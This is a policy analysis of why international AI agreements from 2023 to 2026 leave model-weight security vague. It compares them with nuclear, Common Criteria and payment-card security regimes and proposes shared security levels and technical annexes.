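Protection against theft received little attention in 2026. In May, the G7's digital ministers agreed to further discussions on a mutual understanding of risk assessment frameworks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. Frontier models were advancing so quickly that in June the G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to assess the effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

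The digital ministers met again in October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, by the journalist 春夏冬 (2026), describes the resulting chair's statement. The ministers discussed "appropriate" measures that developers could take at every stage. They also discussed creating a dedicated high-level group but haven't decided to do so. The article mentions no particular security control or level.

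On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They promised common technical standards for evaluating models and managing their risks. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models and acknowledged the danger of abliteration, which removes a model's trained refusals. The declaration has no clause on protecting model weights from theft. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

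| Text | Attacker | Level | Measure | Number | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Insiders, of unstated ability | None | Limited access to weights, insider threat detection | None | Regular review by the company |
| Agencies' guidelines, 2023 | Left to each organisation | None | Hashes of model files, offline backups | None | Security evaluation before release, with no pass mark |
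| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Insiders, of unstated ability | Each company sets its own risk thresholds | Only broad types of safeguard | None | None for security controls |
| ETSI standard, 2025 | Types of attack, such as poisoned data | One baseline | Separate environments, list of assets, hashes | None | Security testing and a guide to assessing conformity |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | None for theft | None | Shutdown mechanisms, but nothing against theft | None | Independent evaluation of models |

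### Reasons the drafters have given

Many of these texts address almost everyone who works with AI. ETSI's definition of a developer includes individuals and any type of business in any sector. The agencies' guidelines cover all machine learning, and the agencies say that not every guideline will suit every organisation, because attackers differ. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) aligns its recommended practices with American performance goals that serve as a minimum for all organisations. A hospital that adapts a small model to read X-rays doesn't need shielded racks, so a text that covers both hospitals and OpenAI has to stay basic or set several levels of security.

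This explains the ETSI standard and the guidelines well. But the Seoul commitments covered only frontier models and a short list of companies, and they were even less specific, so there must be another reason they lacked detail.

The signatories in Seoul pointed to the "evolving state of the science", and the G7 calls its code a "living document". The prospect of change is a good reason to leave out a bandwidth cap in kilobytes per second, but a poor reason to leave out two-person approval, which hardly depends on the latest techniques. Drafters can also revise a text if that is somebody's job. NCSC and CISA promised regular reviews in *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, and ETSI took only eight months to turn its first specification, of April 2025, into a European standard.

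The G7 also presented its code partly as a stopgap for developers to follow while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". That was reasonable in 2023, when governments had barely started. But the laws described earlier still leave most security details to companies, and the signatories in Paris chose general wording again three years later. Each group of drafters can leave the details to another, and few have supplied them so far.

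Secrecy appears in the texts only as a limit on what companies publish. The Seoul signatories promised transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. None of the drafters gives secrecy as the reason for the texts' general wording. It would be a weak reason, because NIST and RAND publish their controls, and a confidential annex can hold the few values that would help an attacker.

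### Explanations that remain inferences

Negotiators may lose detail because every party can object to it. If each of $n$ parties accepts a particular requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others, all of them accept it with probability

$$p^n.$$

If each agency had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a requirement, two agencies would both accept it 90 per cent of the time, but all 23 agencies behind the guidelines would accept it only 31 per cent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty of reaching agreement, because real negotiators persuade one another and trade concessions.

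Consensus can't be the whole explanation. National standards bodies approved ETSI's standard by vote, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, and a vote doesn't require unanimity. The European Code lost its RAND level between drafts, though it was written for a single legal system. Perhaps nobody proposed more detail for the international texts in the first place. Showing that negotiators removed it would require finding earlier drafts that contained it.

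The general wording may also come from copying. The G7 code and the Seoul commitments both refer to "proprietary and unreleased model weights", a phrase from the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that ETSI's standard builds on the agencies' guidelines. Governments can easily agree again on wording they have already accepted, so a general clause can pass from one text to the next without anyone reconsidering whether it should be general.

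States also have no agreed capability threshold. In Seoul, 27 nations committed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Under the companies' commitments, each company was to set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that, more than two years later, the G7 ministers agreed only to consider common methods for assessing risks. Without a threshold, governments can't agree which models need SL4, but they could still agree that every frontier developer must keep a register of the copies of its models. The lack of a threshold therefore explains why frameworks don't set security levels much better than it explains why they omit basic measures.

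The lack of public expertise was a stronger explanation in 2023 than it is now. RAND hadn't yet published its security levels, and the people who knew how to stop state attackers worked in intelligence agencies or under confidentiality agreements. Much of what SL5 requires is still secret or unfinished. But RAND's controls for SL3 had been public for about three months when the Paris signatories met.

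Finally, some governments may not want every company to be secure against spies, because they run spying operations themselves. NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which both defends British networks and breaks into foreign ones. No official has given this as a reason for vague wording. The texts don't mention states as attackers, which is consistent with this explanation, but drafters would also leave them out if they only wanted to avoid a diplomatic quarrel.

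A detailed standard may also contain a deliberate weakness. In 2014, NIST dropped an extremely detailed method of generating random numbers from its recommendations after press reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. An intelligence service that wants to keep its access to systems may gain more from a subtle flaw in an exact standard than from vague wording, which a careful company can interpret strictly. Any detailed AI standard therefore needs public review by experts from several countries.

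Another possible reason is that companies sign some of these texts themselves and have the same incentive to keep them vague as they do under California's law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the G7 leaders in June that they should not cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He was right that governments should write the rules. Drafters need companies' expertise, but companies shouldn't be able to veto minimum requirements.

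The most convincing explanation is that different obstacles removed different kinds of detail, and nobody had a strong reason to put it back. A company gains no licence, customer or exemption by meeting the security clause of the G7 code, so it matters little in practice whether anyone can measure compliance. Measuring compliance matters a great deal in the three fields below.

### Nuclear material: measures by category

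The International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations on guarding nuclear material, INFCIRC/225, sort the material into three categories by type and quantity. These are the main entries for material that has not been in a reactor.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 15 g and 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Between 1 and 5 kg | Between 15 g and 1 kg |
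| Where the operator keeps it | An inner area within a protected area | A protected area | A limited access area |

A site manager with 3 kilograms of plutonium can look up the material's category and then the security measures for that category. In the inner area, for example, people must be under constant surveillance, which two workers can provide by watching each other. The agency also recommends testing the guards with exercises such as mock attacks.

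INFCIRC/225 leaves each state to assess the threat itself rather than specifying the attacker. For the most dangerous material, the state writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that an operator must be able to stop. States generally keep the details secret. They could therefore agree on public measures without agreeing on, or revealing, what their intelligence services knew.

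The International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations for protecting nuclear material, INFCIRC/225, aren't binding, but states put them into national law and suppliers make them a condition of trade. US nuclear cooperation agreements commonly require the recipient to protect material at least as well as INFCIRC/225 recommends, so a country that refuses may have to find another fuel supplier.

AI lacks the simple scale that made categories of nuclear material possible. Two kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, but the ability a model gains from a given amount of training compute keeps changing.

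The likely thief is also different. In nuclear security, governments mainly worried about terrorists and smugglers taking material from civilian sites, so rivals could agree on guards and fences without accusing each other. With frontier models, a rival government is a likely thief. An AI agreement could partly avoid such accusations by starting with controls against criminals and insiders, roughly the attackers covered by SL3, whom every government wants to stop.

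Governments do have similar leverage over supply. Advanced chips come from very few companies, and an exporting country could require buyers to secure their data centres, as the withdrawn American rule did.

### Common Criteria: one test for many countries

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. They grew out of separate American, Canadian and European standards in the 1990s. Like NIST's catalogue, they contain requirements with blanks. A "protection profile" for one type of product lists the threats and the selected requirements, with the blanks filled in. A laboratory then tests the product, and a national authority issues the certificate.

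The evaluation method also measures attackers without naming any country. An evaluator gives an attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. An attack that takes three weeks (4 points), an expert (6), restricted knowledge of the product (3), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores

$$4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18,$$

which is in the "moderate" band of 14 to 19. An AI standard could describe attackers in a similar way, using RAND's figures for people, time and money. No government would have to admit that its own spies belong in the top class.

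More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates under the arrangement that accompanies the standard. Manufacturers wanted this so they could pay for one evaluation and sell in many markets, and governments wanted tested products for their own networks. But since 2014, recognition has generally covered only evaluations at the lower levels or against profiles that the members wrote together, and countries may refuse certificates for products that will protect classified information.

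Copies of a certified firewall are alike, so one test can cover millions of them. A frontier developer has a single research environment that differs from every competitor's and changes daily, so a certificate for it would soon be out of date. Certification suits components much better. Chips with attestation, key stores, data diodes and hardware bandwidth limits are products, and a laboratory in one country could test them for developers everywhere. An inspector would still need to check how each developer had installed them.

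### Payment cards: detail without a treaty

Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, combined their security programmes into one standard in 2004 and in 2006 founded a council to maintain it. The current version contains many of the numbers missing from the AI texts. Passwords generally need at least 12 characters, and businesses must install critical software updates within a month and have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems every three months. Each requirement comes with a testing procedure for assessors to follow.

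The large card brands' rules demand more of shops that handle more transactions, which are easy to count. A shop that handles more than 6 million of a brand's transactions a year generally needs a full annual assessment, while a small one can answer a questionnaire.

The card companies impose the standard through contracts with banks, which pass it on to shops, so no government had to sign anything. A shop that refuses could lose the ability to accept cards. The companies also had reliable evidence of failure, because stolen card numbers lead to fraudulent purchases that customers report. They could agree among themselves on a new edition whenever the old one became outdated.

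Suppliers of chips and cloud computing could play the card companies' role in AI by making security a condition of their contracts, but their motives are mixed. Several of the largest cloud companies build frontier models themselves or invest in companies that do, and a chip maker that refused a wealthy customer would lose a sale to prevent harm that mostly falls on other people. Card companies, by contrast, bear some of the cost of fraud and lose business if people stop trusting cards. A developer whose weights are stolen also has no equivalent of the monthly statement on which cardholders can spot fraud. Large customers, including governments, are more promising enforcers because they can insist on a standard before they sign a contract.

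### The case for leaving the texts general

General texts attract far more countries than detailed ones would. The group supporting the G7's Hiroshima process has 70 members, counting the European Union, according to 春夏冬. Most have no frontier developer, and a long annex on secure enclaves for model weights would give them little reason to join. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the framework behind the code the first such policy package agreed by the G7's leaders and see it as a promising signal of international alignment. Disagreement over details such as access logs might have delayed that agreement by years.

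A mistake in an international text is also harder to correct than one in national guidance. If governments had agreed in 2023 that confidential computing was sufficient protection for weights in use, companies could have relied on a generation of chips that left their own memory unencrypted, and cited the agreement in response to complaints. Even a sound minimum can become the most a company will do. Countries also differ in their laws on vetting and privacy, and the G7 code expressly lets them apply its actions in different ways.

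These are good arguments for a short, general main text, but much weaker ones against adding a more detailed document that only countries with frontier developers need to use. The drawbacks of generality also grow as more companies take part. By October 2026, 31 organisations had answered the voluntary questionnaire on how they follow the G7 code, up from 19 in the first round. If all 31 wrote that their controls were "robust", readers would learn almost nothing about those controls.

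The questionnaire may be the easiest place to start. It could include the fixed questions suggested earlier for California, about who can read the weights and how long it would take to send out a copy, without any change to the code. Companies would still choose their own controls, but outsiders could compare them.

### Ways to add the detail

Governments could first agree on shared definitions of security levels. RAND's attacker classes already provide most of the content. Shared definitions would let a regulator in Canada and a customer in Japan mean the same thing by SL3, and would place very little burden on anyone. They wouldn't specify what a company must install, and companies would argue about whether a different arrangement was equivalent.

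A technical annex would settle more of those arguments. The right-hand column of this table gives illustrative examples of how an annex for SL3 could complete phrases that governments and standards bodies have already accepted.

| Existing phrase | Source | Possible entry in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| "Limited access" to weights | G7 code | Two people approve every access, and the company reviews the list of authorised people every 90 days |
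| "Proportionate protections" | ETSI standard | Encrypted storage, keys held in hardware and a register of every copy |
| "Standard cybersecurity best practices" | Agencies' guidelines | A named edition of a published control set for SL3 |
| "Regularly review security measures" | G7 code | A yearly exercise in which ten testers spend three months trying to copy out a marked file |

Someone has to keep such an annex current. The G7 has no permanent secretariat and its presidency rotates every year, so an annex could easily be neglected, as the old guidance for American chemical plants was. The high-level group that ministers discussed in October could do this work if they create and staff it.

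A standards body already has staff and procedures for revision. The G7 ministers named three candidates: ETSI, ISO and IEC working jointly, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. ETSI could act soonest because it already has an AI standard. It could publish a supplement for frontier developers that replaces "proportionate protections" with measures for each level. European standards spread quickly once ETSI has adopted them. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the current AI standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

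Large companies can afford to send more people to standards committees than universities or small countries can, and specialists who know how states attack may not be free to explain why a measure is necessary. Governments should therefore decide which attacker each security level must stop and let the committees work out how. They should also ask intelligence agencies from several countries to check the result, because an agency is more likely to point out a weakness if another agency might exploit it.

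Mutual recognition of audits would save the most work. On the earlier assumption of one working day for each of RAND's 262 controls, six countries that each audited the same 12 developers would need

$$6 \times 12 \times 262 = 18{,}864$$

working days a year, against 3,144 if they accepted one another's results. Recognition would also reduce the number of people who see a company's weaknesses. But it can't come first, because countries need the same levels and tests before they can accept each other's certificates. It also requires trust that may not exist. A French regulator might hesitate to rely on American assessors whose government has an interest in the company's success. Starting with tested components, as under the Common Criteria, would give the countries some practice at lower stakes.

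The quickest way to any of this is probably an agreement among a few states. Some already work together in pairs. Canada and Britain, for instance, renewed a partnership on AI security in October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). A small group can exchange some secret information, and it needs fewer compromises than the 70 supporters of the Hiroshima process.

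The United States matters most because so many leading developers are American. In June, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, which led the G7 to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme for giving other countries access. Such a scheme could provide the missing reason to comply. A partner that wanted to host a model's weights in its own data centre would first have to meet SL3, much as a country that wants nuclear fuel has to guard it. A partner that only used the model through an interface would need far less security. The United States would have to accept the same standard at home, or its partners would reasonably see the condition as a way to control them.

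China's absence would matter less in a security agreement than in a treaty to limit what countries build, though critics may object that China has several leading developers. Countries outside a treaty on limits could carry on building, which would be a serious defect. A lock on an American data centre, by contrast, keeps thieves out whether or not China has signed the document that describes it, and Chinese developers that keep their weights private could adopt the same public standard against criminals without joining the agreement. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so its government could put a first annex on the agenda even though it didn't sign in Paris.
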